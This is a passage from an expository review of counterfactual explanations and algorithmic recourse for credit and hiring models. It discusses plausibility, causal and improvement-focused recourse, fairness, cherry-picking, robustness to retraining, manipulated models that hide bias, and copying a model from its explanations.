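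| Credit card default, boosted trees | 6% | 13% | 83% |
| Census income, boosted trees | 1% | 14% | 90% |
| German credit, neural network | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Credit card default, neural network | 1% | 11% | 93% |
| Census income, neural network | 11% | 58% | 87% |

In most rows, P2CE's counterfactuals were about as likely as real people to be classed as outliers. This is better evidence than OCEAN's 100%, although both outlier detectors are isolation forests and may miss the same outliers. P2CE also uses approximate SHAP values to decide which groups of changes can't alter the prediction, so it may discard a good counterfactual.

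A counterfactual can pass a sound outlier test and still be poor advice. In one case from the census data, an unmarried person who works 30 hours a week has a predicted probability of 0.32 of having a high income. Two of DiCE's four suggestions raise the working week to 97 hours. P2CE's three suggestions combine marriage with a 52-hour week, with a degree, or with a 36-hour week and a capital gain of $7,520. All three describe ordinary people, but they are not much use to someone who doesn't want to marry.

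### Changing the model instead

All these remedies restrict the search without changing the model. A model that would approve a teenager with 25 years in the job will still do so after the explanation program excludes such cases. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) argue that responsibility for plausibility belongs with the model rather than the search, since a method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that also has many implausible ones. They propose training the model so that a faithful search finds plausible counterfactuals to begin with.

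During training, their program repeatedly takes some of the records and searches for counterfactuals by following the slope of the model's output. It compares each finished counterfactual with a real record of the desired class, then adjusts the model to favour the real record and disfavour the counterfactual. These two adjustments gradually cancel out as the counterfactuals become more realistic. The program also keeps unfinished counterfactuals that have moved only slightly from the original record and trains the model to give them the original label. These serve as adversarial examples, a term that here covers any slightly changed record, even one that doesn't meet Freiesleben's condition that the model gets it wrong.

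Users can also protect a feature that people can't change, such as age. The program then ignores any implausibility in that feature, which pushes the model to rely more on other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, this makes linear models less sensitive to the protected feature.

They compared neural networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets. Their main measure of implausibility was the average distance from a counterfactual to real records of the desired class. This distance fell by 59% on one artificial dataset but by only 10% to 11% on California house prices and two sets of credit records. It did not change significantly on the census data, perhaps because many of the features are categories, which made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. A second measure, which compares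 the counterfactuals as a group with the real records, improved by 25% to 63% on these four real datasets.

Protecting a feature had less consistent effects. The distance from an input to a valid counterfactual fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit and by 44% on the house prices, but rose by 18% on the credit card data and by 35% on images of digits. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that in the last two cases the extra distance needed for plausibility outweighed the reduction from protecting a feature. On Give Me Some Credit, where the distance fell most, the network's measured sensitivity to age rose instead of falling, from 0.16 to 0.71.

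The method also made the networks harder to fool with adversarial examples on all the datasets. But it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so it doesn't work for ordinary decision trees or forests. A bank that uses those still has to restrict the search, and should separately check the unrestricted counterfactuals to see whether the model approves applicants who couldn't exist.

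## From a changed prediction to something a person can do

Density and outlier tests can show that people like the one in the counterfactual exist, but not that the applicant could become one of them. A bank can fix some features, allow others only to increase, and make one change depend on another feature, as when a lender gives credit only to people with a permanent visa. The same change can also be harder for some people than for others. For example, taking a second job is much harder for someone with small children.

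Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built a search around such rules. They define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired decision from a fixed model by changing features she can act on. Their method is for linear models, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of her features is high enough. It solves the problem

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

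where *a* lists the change to each feature and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to this person. Each changeable feature gets a grid of permitted values, so the number of credit cards can fall from 5 to 3 but not to 0.5. An integer-programming solver then finds the cheapest permitted change or proves that none exists, which took less than a tenth of a second in their tests. Repeating the search for other combinations of features produces a list of options, which they call a flipset.

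Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change in percentiles of the population. For flipsets, they use a logarithm that gives the same step a higher score near the top. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income scores log(0.50/0.45), or 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th scores log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. To audit a whole model, they use the largest percentile change a person has to make in any one feature.

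Ustun and colleagues audited models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. A routine setting that makes a model use fewer features had little effect on accuracy, but at high values it left some people with no recourse. For those who still had recourse, the median change they needed to make rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. People lacked recourse because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults, so that an old default stops counting against a person. In another audit, they trained a model without anyone under 35. The median change young adults needed was then 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

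Constraints help only if someone thinks of the right ones. In the second audit, the changes listed for one 28-year-old included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. The program allowed this because it held only age and number of dependants fixed.

### Testing "income above 40"

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind advice of this kind. The bank told Ana that she would have got the loan with an income above 40 thousand, which is a simple example for testing each assumption.

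A counterfactual explanation assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Ana could look for a better-paid job, wait for a raise or work longer hours, and these affect her other features differently. The loan tree ignores years in the job once income is above 40, so she can safely change jobs. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment together. A new job with the recommended income would then reset length of employment to zero and could lead to another refusal. If the applicant waited for a raise instead, both features would rise, and a smaller raise than the bank had named might be enough. An applicant who is told only about income would not know that changing jobs carries this risk. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with flipsets, and suggest listing the features that must not change or adding a safety margin.

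The statement also assumes that distance can be measured in units taken from the training data. A year in the job might be equivalent to £5,000 of income in one lender's data and £10,000 in another's, but neither figure shows how long a change would take Ana. If a raise would take six months of hard work, and six more months in the same job would also qualify her for the loan, she might as well wait.

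The third assumption is that the loan can be considered separately from the rest of Ana's life. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance. He is unlikely to stay in his current job just because a lender's explanation recommends longer employment. Higher income, by contrast, is useful for much more than a loan, so Ana might reasonably prefer to earn more even if a smaller change would also get her the loan.

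Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that going further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. More income never hurts in the loan tree, but another model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant could wait too long. Approved loans can also have different interest rates. An income of 41 thousand might get Ana a loan at a rate she would never accept, while a cheaper loan might require her to reduce her debts. The bank decides which option to tell her about and could choose the more profitable one.

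The bank could give better advice if it knew about Ana's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the explanation is supposed to increase her autonomy but the bank would have to invade her privacy to provide it. Offering her several counterfactuals would let her choose for herself, but a long enough list would reveal the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

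### When one change causes another

Ben's nearest counterfactual has an income above £40,000 and a debt ratio of at most 35%. A raise alone can meet both conditions, because the debt ratio is his debt payments divided by his income. He pays £13,680 a year, which is 38% of his £36,000 income. If his income rises to £41,000 and his payments stay the same, the ratio falls to 33.4% and the tree approves him.

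That link is simple arithmetic, but others depend on how people behave. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a woman with an income of 75 thousand and savings of 25 thousand. The bank approves anyone whose income plus five times their savings reaches 225 thousand. People in the example save 30% of their income, so each extra thousand of income adds 300 to savings.

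| Change | Income | Savings | Income + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Income, with savings held constant | 100 | 25 | 225 |
| Savings only | 75 | 30 | 225 |
| Income, with savings allowed to follow | 85 | 28 | 225 |

The nearest counterfactual that changes only her income raises it by 25 thousand, when a raise of 10 thousand would be enough. The nearest one overall changes only her savings, to 30 thousand. Under Karimi and colleagues' measure of effort, which divides each change by the feature's range, saving that much takes about twice as much effort as getting the smaller raise, because the measure doesn't count the extra savings that follow from a raise. However, those savings take time to build up. If she reapplied the day after her raise, her total would be 85 + 125 = 210, and the bank would refuse her again.

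Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the cheapest actions instead of the nearest altered instance:

minimise cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x*ᴬ) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *A* is a set of feasible actions and *x*ᴬ is the person's record after those actions have had their effects. If she acts on feature *i* directly, its new value is *xᵢ* + *δᵢ*, where *δᵢ* is the size of her change. Otherwise it is

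*xᵢ*ᴬ = *xᵢ* + *gᵢ*(its causes afterwards) − *gᵢ*(its causes before)

where *gᵢ* is the equation that gives feature *i* from its causes. For savings, this comes to 25 + 0.3 × 85 − 0.3 × 75 = 28. The formula keeps whatever is particular to the person, such as the 2.5 thousand by which her savings already exceed 30% of her income.

This approach separates features that can't change, such as race, from those that change only through something else, such as a credit score. A search that held the credit score constant would miss the effect of higher savings on it. Side effects can also make the advice fail. In another example, a farming team moves its rice paddy to the altitude that a counterfactual recommends, but the higher site is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

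To use the formula, the bank must know which features affect which others, and by how much, and must assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Karimi and colleagues admit that such knowledge is rarely available. Shmueli and colleagues add that researchers who estimate causal effects usually start from a theory of their subject, and it isn't obvious what that theory would be for a model of loan default. But ordinary counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, that no feature affects any other or that people can hold the other features constant without effort.

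Karimi and colleagues tried their method on German credit data, using causal links they assumed and equations they fitted to the records. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was six years older. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 refused applicants, advice taken from nearest counterfactuals required more effort than their method's advice, on average 39% more with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. If the causal model is right, their method can't do worse by its own measure, so only the size of the difference is informative.

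Better wording might solve part of the problem. Sokol and Flach wanted explanations to list which features must stay the same, and *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) proposes that they also state which features may change along with the altered one. The bank could then say that an income of 85 thousand would have been enough, provided that savings had risen with it.

### Getting approved and being able to repay

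The woman in this example could also raise her savings to 30 by borrowing from her family, which Karimi and colleagues mention as one way to increase a bank balance. The bank would approve her, but she would have a new debt. Like Freiesleben's applicant who claims extra pets, she would be no more likely to repay the loan.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome that the model is meant to predict. If a hospital predicts Covid from visitors' symptoms, for example, cough drops can change the prediction, but a vaccination lowers the actual risk. Their method keeps the search for the cheapest action but replaces the condition on the prediction with one on the outcome:

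minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to P(*Y* = 1 after *a* | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *γ*

*Y* = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan, and *γ* is the required probability, such as 0.95. do(*a*) means that the person carries out the action *a*, rather than belonging to a group that already has those values. The method recommends changing only causes of the outcome.

König and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary counterfactuals and with Karimi and colleagues' causal method on four simulated datasets. In one, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The two older methods recommended only that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for example by uploading changes more often. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In the three datasets where people could game the model, the older methods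 led to almost no real improvement.

The new method's advice took more effort to follow, and the simulation gave the method correct causal knowledge that a real employer would seldom have. An applicant who needs the job might reasonably prefer the easier advice. König and colleagues reply that a company that promises to honour the easier advice commits itself to wrong decisions, and that without a promise, people may waste their effort. They think gaming the model may be justified if it serves a morally questionable purpose.

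### When many people follow the advice

In the one dataset where every feature was a cause of the outcome, Karimi and colleagues' method led to improvement in only about half of cases. It stopped as soon as the predicted chance of success reached 50%. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that stopping there can make a model less accurate. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying. It makes 10 mistakes, because 10 of them would have repaid. All 100 then follow the bank's advice until their predicted chance reaches 50%, and the bank approves them. It now makes 50 mistakes if their real chances have also risen to 50%, or 90 if only their records have changed.

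Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse increases the error rate of the best possible classifier in this way whenever some refused people act on it and the boundary lies where both outcomes are equally likely. The error rate also rose in a large majority of their experiments on simulated and real data. They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that the whole approach needs rethinking.

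That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In the example, 40 more people become able to repay, a benefit that a count of mistakes doesn't include. The damage also depends on sending people to the boundary. If the bank sent them to a point where 95% repay, it would make 5 mistakes instead of the original 10. Fokkema and colleagues note that plausibility methods such as DACE and OCEAN don't ensure this, because they check whether a case is typical, not how likely it is to turn out well.

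A bank that expects people to follow its advice might tighten its model in advance. Fokkema and colleagues find that if applicants change only their records, tightening the model restores the original error rate, so everyone's effort is wasted. If applicants really improve, tightening can reduce errors below the original level.

#### Retraining on people who took the advice

A bank may also retrain its model on the people who followed its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice *performatively valid* if, among the people who follow it, the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would accept. Advising job applicants to be more active on GitHub can easily fail this test. If many of them use tools that upload changes automatically, activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model no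 longer uses it.

They prove that, if no hidden factors affect several features at once, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The first is by telling people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which is an effect of skill. The second can occur even if the advice tells people to change a real cause. In their example, the employer accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who also tend to lack autonomy, a trait the employer can't observe. If these applicants all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of all people with degrees are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

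König and colleagues show that advice about causes is safe under certain further conditions, for example if the unobserved influences are redrawn before people reapply. They also simulated retraining with five kinds of artificial data and one model of college grades. In the college example, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. People who had followed improvement-focused advice kept their acceptance rate in every setting. They deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so these figures illustrate how badly advice can fail but don't measure how often it does.

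#### Competing for a fixed number of places

Even if the model stays the same, a lender with a limited number of loans may have to raise its cut-off. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studied lenders that accept a fixed share of applicants, usually the top 40%. Refused applicants who aimed for the old cut-off made the effort to change but were hardly more likely to be accepted than if they had done nothing.

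Jabbari's method chooses whom to advise and how high each person should aim. On Californian census data, allowing larger changes raised the success rate of refused applicants from 9.6% to 51.4%, but also raised the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success rate at a cost of 0.61. Because the number of places is fixed, every refused applicant who gets in displaces someone else.

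*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) treats the related problem of several lenders with limited places as one of matching people to lenders. Suppose Ana would need a change of 0.4 to qualify at one bank and 0.5 at another, while Ben would need 0.7 and 2.2. Both need less change at the first bank, but it has only one loan left. The two changes add up to 2.6 if Ana takes that loan, but only 1.2 if Ben does. The paper's method finds the best overall arrangement and can also shift capacity to the banks where people need smaller changes. It requires a central planner, which competing banks don't have, and requires Ana to accept slightly worse advice for Ben's sake.

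### Unequal advice

Methods that aim for the best overall result can treat groups differently. On census income data, Jabbari's method recommended action to 84% of the refused men who could have reached the old cut-off, but to only 67% of the women. The men's chances of acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points and the women's by 11. Leaving gender out of a model doesn't guarantee equal recourse either. When Ustun and colleagues did this with German credit data, they found that recourse could still be harder for one gender than the other, even among people with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk.

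Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to build fairness into the search. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar counterfactuals. For groups, they consider whether members can reach the favourable decision through comparable changes (equal effectiveness) and whether they have a similar number of options (equal choice of recourse). A hybrid version combines individual and group fairness. Their program uses reinforcement learning, trying out changes and receiving rewards for valid, plausible and fair results. They report that on three datasets it achieved both kinds of fairness while keeping the counterfactuals close and plausible.

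They regard it as a sign of bias if one applicant hears that she needs a higher salary while another with similar finances hears that she needs a co-signer and a better credit score. This can happen without any bias between groups. Ana and Ben get different advice only because they fall on opposite sides of the 35% split. Fairer advice also can't correct an unfair model. If a model demands more of women than of men, a search can equalise the advice only by giving men harder suggestions than they need. The difference in the smallest change each group needs is better evidence of the problem, and a bank should measure it before adjusting explanations.

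### Explanations that are not advice

Most of these objections apply only when a counterfactual is used as a recommendation. If Ana already earns 42 thousand, she can tell from the bank's statement that the bank has her income wrong. Karimi and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are useful for finding such errors.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup also separate recourse from contesting a decision. They describe someone who can't attend an event because a model associates his country of origin with high Covid risk. Getting vaccinated might get him in, but advising him to do so would hide why he was excluded. A counterfactual that changes his country of origin would give him grounds to object.

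An actionability constraint would remove this counterfactual. The bias would stay hidden, as it did from the white students in the law-school example. Barocas and colleagues warn that the applicant may then wrongly believe she controlled the outcome. A bank therefore needs at least two searches. One should let every feature change, to show what the decision depended on. Another should include the applicant's constraints and whatever the bank knows about causes, to suggest what she could do next.

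## Competing counterfactuals, and what happens when the model changes

Many valid counterfactuals usually remain even after the bank applies an applicant's constraints. If the bank mentions only one, the choice depends on how it measures distance and scales each feature.

The table compares the smallest change that moves Ana into leaf 4 (a higher income) with the smallest that moves her into leaf 3 (less debt and more years in the job). Ten points of debt ratio and 5 years in the job each count as one unit of change throughout.

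| Income that counts as one unit | How the bank combines the changes | Leaf 4 | Leaf 3 | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | sum | 0.4 | 1.4 | leaf 4 |
| 3.5 thousand | sum | 1.14 | 1.4 | leaf 4 |
| 3.5 thousand | largest single change | 1.14 | 1.0 | leaf 3 |
| 2 thousand | sum | 2.0 | 1.4 | leaf 3 |
| any | number of features changed | 1 | 2 | leaf 4 |

All of these settings are reasonable. De Oliveira and colleagues use versions of all three ways of combining changes, because people differ in what they find feasible. Explanations also vary with the search method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for one applicant in a set of Australian credit data.

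### Choosing after seeing the answers

Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations give decision makers "unchecked power". *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines one abuse of that power. A lender cherry-picks if it generates several counterfactuals and reports one that does not rank first under its own criterion.

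In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual is a man with an income of €28,000. Another is a 31-year-old woman with an income of €26,000 and a permanent job. The lender prefers explanations that change few features, so it should report the first, which changes two features rather than three. But if it wants to hide the role of gender, it can report the second and claim to have used Euclidean distance on scaled features. By that measure, the second is closer, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who knows only the stated one has no reason to object.

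Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking is hard to detect even when the auditor has full access to the procedure. Legitimate differences between methods often affected proximity, plausibility and sparsity more than deliberate selection did. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. But a fixed procedure isn't enough, because a lender that had chosen scaled distance in advance would still hide the role of gender. This wouldn't count as cherry-picking, since the definition of cherry-picking assumes that the criterion is sound. An auditor who can run the model should therefore also change gender alone and see which decisions change.

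### Several answers at once

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several different counterfactuals may often help more than the closest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, turned this into a search for a whole set. Their method, DiCE, looks for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *cₖ* that minimise

(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f(cᵢ)*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ *d(cᵢ, x)* − *λ*₂ det(*K*)

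The first term penalises candidates that don't get the desired prediction. Unlike a squared gap, it falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, so it doesn't push candidates towards extreme values. The second term is the candidates' average distance from the original instance. The last term rewards variety through the determinant of a matrix *K*, whose entry for each pair of candidates is 1/(1 + their distance).

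For two candidates, the determinant is 1 − *s*², where *s* is their entry in the table. Suppose the bank considers telling Ana about incomes of 41 and 42. With 10 thousand of income as one unit, these are 0.1 apart, so *s* is 0.91 and the determinant is 0.17. The nearest points in leaves 3 and 4 are 1.8 apart, so *s* is 0.36 and the determinant is 0.87. With DiCE's settings of *λ*₁ = 0.5 and *λ*₂ = 1, the first pair scores 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.10 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.87 = −0.42. The pair with the lower score is chosen, so the bank would tell Ana about both leaves, even though the second pair is further from her on average.

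In tests on 500 people from each of four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. Methods without the variety term produced more duplicate or invalid counterfactuals as the sets grew. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original.

The person who receives such a set still has to sort through it. One of DiCE's examples is an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job, whom the model predicts to earn at most $50,000. Her four counterfactuals include a married man of 65 with a master's degree and a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. The only one that keeps her age has her finish professional school, get married and work 57 hours a week. Mothilal and colleagues expect people to respond to a first set by adding constraints and asking for another. They tested whether the sets convey how the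 model behaves, but they used a simple program in place of a human reader.

A list like MOC's, which omits candidates that another one beats, is called a Pareto set. As Dandl and colleagues point out, it lets the user weigh the measures after seeing the options. But it doesn't guarantee variety. If one unit is 10 thousand of income, Ana's move to leaf 4 beats her move to leaf 3 on total size, largest change and number of features. A Pareto set based on these three measures would then omit leaf 3, the only route open to her if her employer has frozen her pay. If one unit is 3.5 thousand, the largest change is smaller for leaf 3 than for leaf 4, so leaf 3 stays in the set.

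Pareto sets can also be too long to read. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) pools the output of several methods and removes candidates that are invalid, not actionable or worse than another on every measure. This shrinks the pool by 88% on average. A final step then picks one compromise, but someone again has to decide what counts as a good one. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) keeps the set and uses a language model to explain it to users.

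### When the bank retrains

All these choices assume that the model stays the same. The bank told Ana that an income just above 40 thousand would get her the loan, and she now earns 40,500. If new records move the loan tree's income split from 40 to 41 thousand, the bank will refuse her again. The more distant counterfactual, reducing her debt ratio to 20% and staying in her job for more than 5 years, would have been safer here, because she would then get the loan wherever the income split moved.

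Training a random forest twice on the same data with different random seeds gives different forests, which can make different predictions. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, measured how much this affects counterfactuals. They set aside five people, trained a forest on everyone else and used OCEAN to find the nearest counterfactual for each of the five. Then they trained a second forest on the same records and checked whether it gave each counterfactual the same prediction. They did this 40 times per dataset with forests of 100 trees, and 20 times with forests of 400.

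| Data | Counterfactuals that survive, 100 trees | Counterfactuals that survive, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 80% | 89% |
| Census income | 62% | 59% |
| Students | 39% | 53% |
| German credit | 35% | 47% |
| Online news | 32% | 49% |
| Credit card default | 27% | 39% |
| Spam | 17% | 24% |

An exact search stops as soon as half the trees vote for the desired prediction. If a newly trained tree has a 50% chance of voting the same way, a new forest is about as likely to give the desired prediction as not. Many of the survival rates are below 50%, probably because the search finds points where the first forest's trees happened to vote for the desired prediction by luck. Counterfactuals survived best where a few features dominated the predictions, especially features with few possible values, as in the defendants' records.

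Requiring more votes makes a counterfactual more likely to survive when the forest is retrained. If each tree votes independently and approves a given instance with probability *p*, the number of approvals among *N* trees follows a binomial distribution. For 100 trees, *p* must be about 0.57 for a new forest to approve with 90% probability, and about 0.62 for 99%. Forel and colleagues use the first forest's share of votes as an estimate of *p*, so the search looks for a counterfactual with 57 or 62 votes instead of 50. This achieved the intended survival rate on every dataset except spam, where they had to add a further margin for error in the estimate. They report that distance increased only slightly, but they show this in a graph without giving figures.

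#### Small and large changes to the data

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) removed a single record from the German credit data and retrained a boosted-tree model. Only 73% of the counterfactuals from feature tweaking and from FOCUS remained valid, compared with 84% for FACE and 92.5% for the nearest real record.

They argue that a high score isn't enough to make a counterfactual safe, because a tree ensemble's output can drop sharply a short distance away. Their stability measure therefore takes 1,000 random points around the counterfactual and computes

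stability = average score − standard deviation of the scores

If the model's scores around two counterfactuals both average 0.7, but the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.25, their stabilities are 0.65 and 0.45. The RobX method starts with a counterfactual from any other method. If that counterfactual's stability is too low, RobX moves it step by step towards real records that are stable enough, and stops when the counterfactual is stable enough too.

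In a harder test, Dutta and colleagues trained one model on half of the training data and another, with a slightly different setting, on the other half. HELOC is a set of home-equity credit records. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, and distances are sums of the changes in the features.

| Data and starting method | Survive without and with RobX | Distance without and with RobX |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, feature tweaking | 18.7% and 100% | 0.19 and 1.55 |
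| HELOC, FOCUS | 29.5% and 100% | 0.21 and 1.52 |
| HELOC, nearest real record | 35.1% and 100% | 0.96 and 1.61 |
| HELOC, FACE | 89.4% and 100% | 2.86 and 2.30 |
| German credit, feature tweaking | 55.7% and 92.6% | 0.13 and 2.17 |
| German credit, FOCUS | 65.7% and 96.5% | 0.37 and 2.18 |

Dutta and colleagues describe the added distance as slight, but for feature tweaking the distance grew about eightfold on HELOC and almost seventeenfold on the German credit data. Their own results suggest an alternative with shorter distances. When they had FOCUS aim for a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5 on HELOC, 92.2% of the counterfactuals survived at a distance of 0.59, well under half of RobX's. But many more of them were outliers. Forel and colleagues also found that RobX's counterfactuals on the spam data often failed when only the random seed changed.

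No method can guard against all possible changes. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble, there is another that makes all the counterfactuals in a dataset invalid. They can limit the risk only by assuming that the new model resembles the old one. For real records that pass the stability test, they prove that the chance of failure is at most

*V*² / (*V*² + (*τ* − 0.5)²)

where *τ* is the required stability and *V* limits how much the score of a real record varies between retrained models. If *V* is 0.1 and *τ* is 0.7, the chance is at most 20%. The proof also assumes that a counterfactual's average score across retrained models exceeds its stability, which a bank can't check in advance.

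A bank could avoid the problem by recording its advice and approving anyone who has followed it, whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues object that this would take a lot of storage and that the bank might refuse someone almost identical to a person it had approved. The storage objection is weak, because banks keep records of their applicants anyway. The unequal treatment is a real drawback, but it seems better than breaking a promise to someone who spent a year acting on it.

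#### Equally accurate models

A bank may also replace its model with a different kind. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tests counterfactuals computed for one model on others with similar accuracy, including linear models and random forests. It compares two methods that look for small changes with one that uses an autoencoder to stay close to the data.

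Pawelczyk and colleagues plot the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid without listing the values, so these figures are approximate. On the Give Me Some Credit data, roughly 70% or more stayed valid after a switch to another model of the same kind. On HELOC, fewer than about 15% stayed valid after a switch from a linear model to a forest, whichever method had produced them. The autoencoder's counterfactuals stayed valid more often in nearly every comparison, but they required larger changes. The researchers prove that with a perfect autoencoder, the changes would be at most twice as large as the smallest possible, and they expect real autoencoders to do worse.

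Forel and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they required plausibility through an isolation forest or a penalty for outliers, the distance rose considerably but few more counterfactuals survived. This is probably because their search still stopped at half the votes, though in a region with more data, while the autoencoder tends to move further past the boundary. If so, a bank that wants durable advice should directly require a score well past the boundary and treat plausibility as a separate requirement.

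More recent work tries to cover many models at once. *ElliCE* (2026) considers the Rashomon set, which contains all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It approximates this set with an ellipsoid and looks for counterfactuals that are valid for every model inside. The guarantee holds only for the approximation, so a good model outside the ellipsoid could still reject the applicant. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) uses formal argumentation to combine models that may disagree. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to look for a Pareto set, without a guarantee of finding all of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2024 method that returns a whole region of valid counterfactuals, so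 that an applicant who slightly misses the recommended values still succeeds.

### Models that hide unequal treatment

Auditors can use counterfactuals to check whether a model requires larger changes from one group than from another. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest company can train a neural network to pass this check. In these manipulated models, a gradient-based search gets stuck at counterfactuals that require similarly large changes from both groups, but after a small change to the favoured group's records, it finds counterfactuals that require much smaller changes. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year is enough.

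They tested four search methods on German credit records and on data about violent crime in American communities. With Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the small change, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8. Across all the methods and datasets, the counterfactual an auditor would see was between 1.8 and 20.1 times as far away as the hidden one. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than normal ones, and checks for outliers on the crime data did not expose them.

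Adding random noise to the starting point of the search was the best defence tested. For Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data, it reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2. Smaller models and fewer changeable features also helped. The attack assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use, which is plausible if the audit rules are public.

Slack and colleagues did not test decision trees or forests. This particular trick should not work against an exact search on a tree ensemble, because the search returns the nearest counterfactual wherever it starts. If a small change to a man's record leads to an easy counterfactual, that counterfactual is also close to his original record, so an exact search would find it or a closer one.

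### What counterfactuals disclose

The precision that protects auditors also reveals the model. An exact counterfactual from a tree ensemble lies at a split point, so "above 40" gives Ana one of the loan tree's thresholds. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved that someone who can request enough exact counterfactuals can build a copy of a tree or forest that makes the same prediction for every possible input. Their method needed far fewer requests for single trees than an earlier one with the same guarantee, and it was the first to offer that guarantee for forests. The number of requests grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because many trees in a large forest are partly redundant.

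The result assumes that a person can submit invented cases and restrict each search to a chosen range of inputs. An online service might allow this, but a bank that sends one letter to each real applicant reveals much less. Avoiding exact counterfactuals wouldn't prevent copying. Khouna and colleagues also tested two older attacks that train an imitation of the model, which worked better with DiCE's counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because DiCE's were more varied. Offering an applicant more varied options can therefore reveal more about the model to a competitor.

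Methods such as FACE, which return real records, may show one customer's details to another. A bank can avoid this by giving applicants only generated cases.

Khouna and colleagues see a conflict between transparency and protecting intellectual property, and they call for explanations that reveal less. But an auditor could use an exact copy of the model to choose the distance measure, let gender or race change, and find the counterfactuals that the bank had left out.

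## What recipients understand, and what the law entitles them to

Researchers have mostly judged counterfactuals by properties that a program can calculate, such as validity and distance, and have seldom tested them on people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) covers 117 papers, 36 of which (31%) included a user study. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people and 7 compared it with another method. Some later papers mistakenly cite that 7% as the share with any user testing. These shares may have risen since 2021. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that many existing user studies had too few participants, unbalanced materials or unsuitable statistics.

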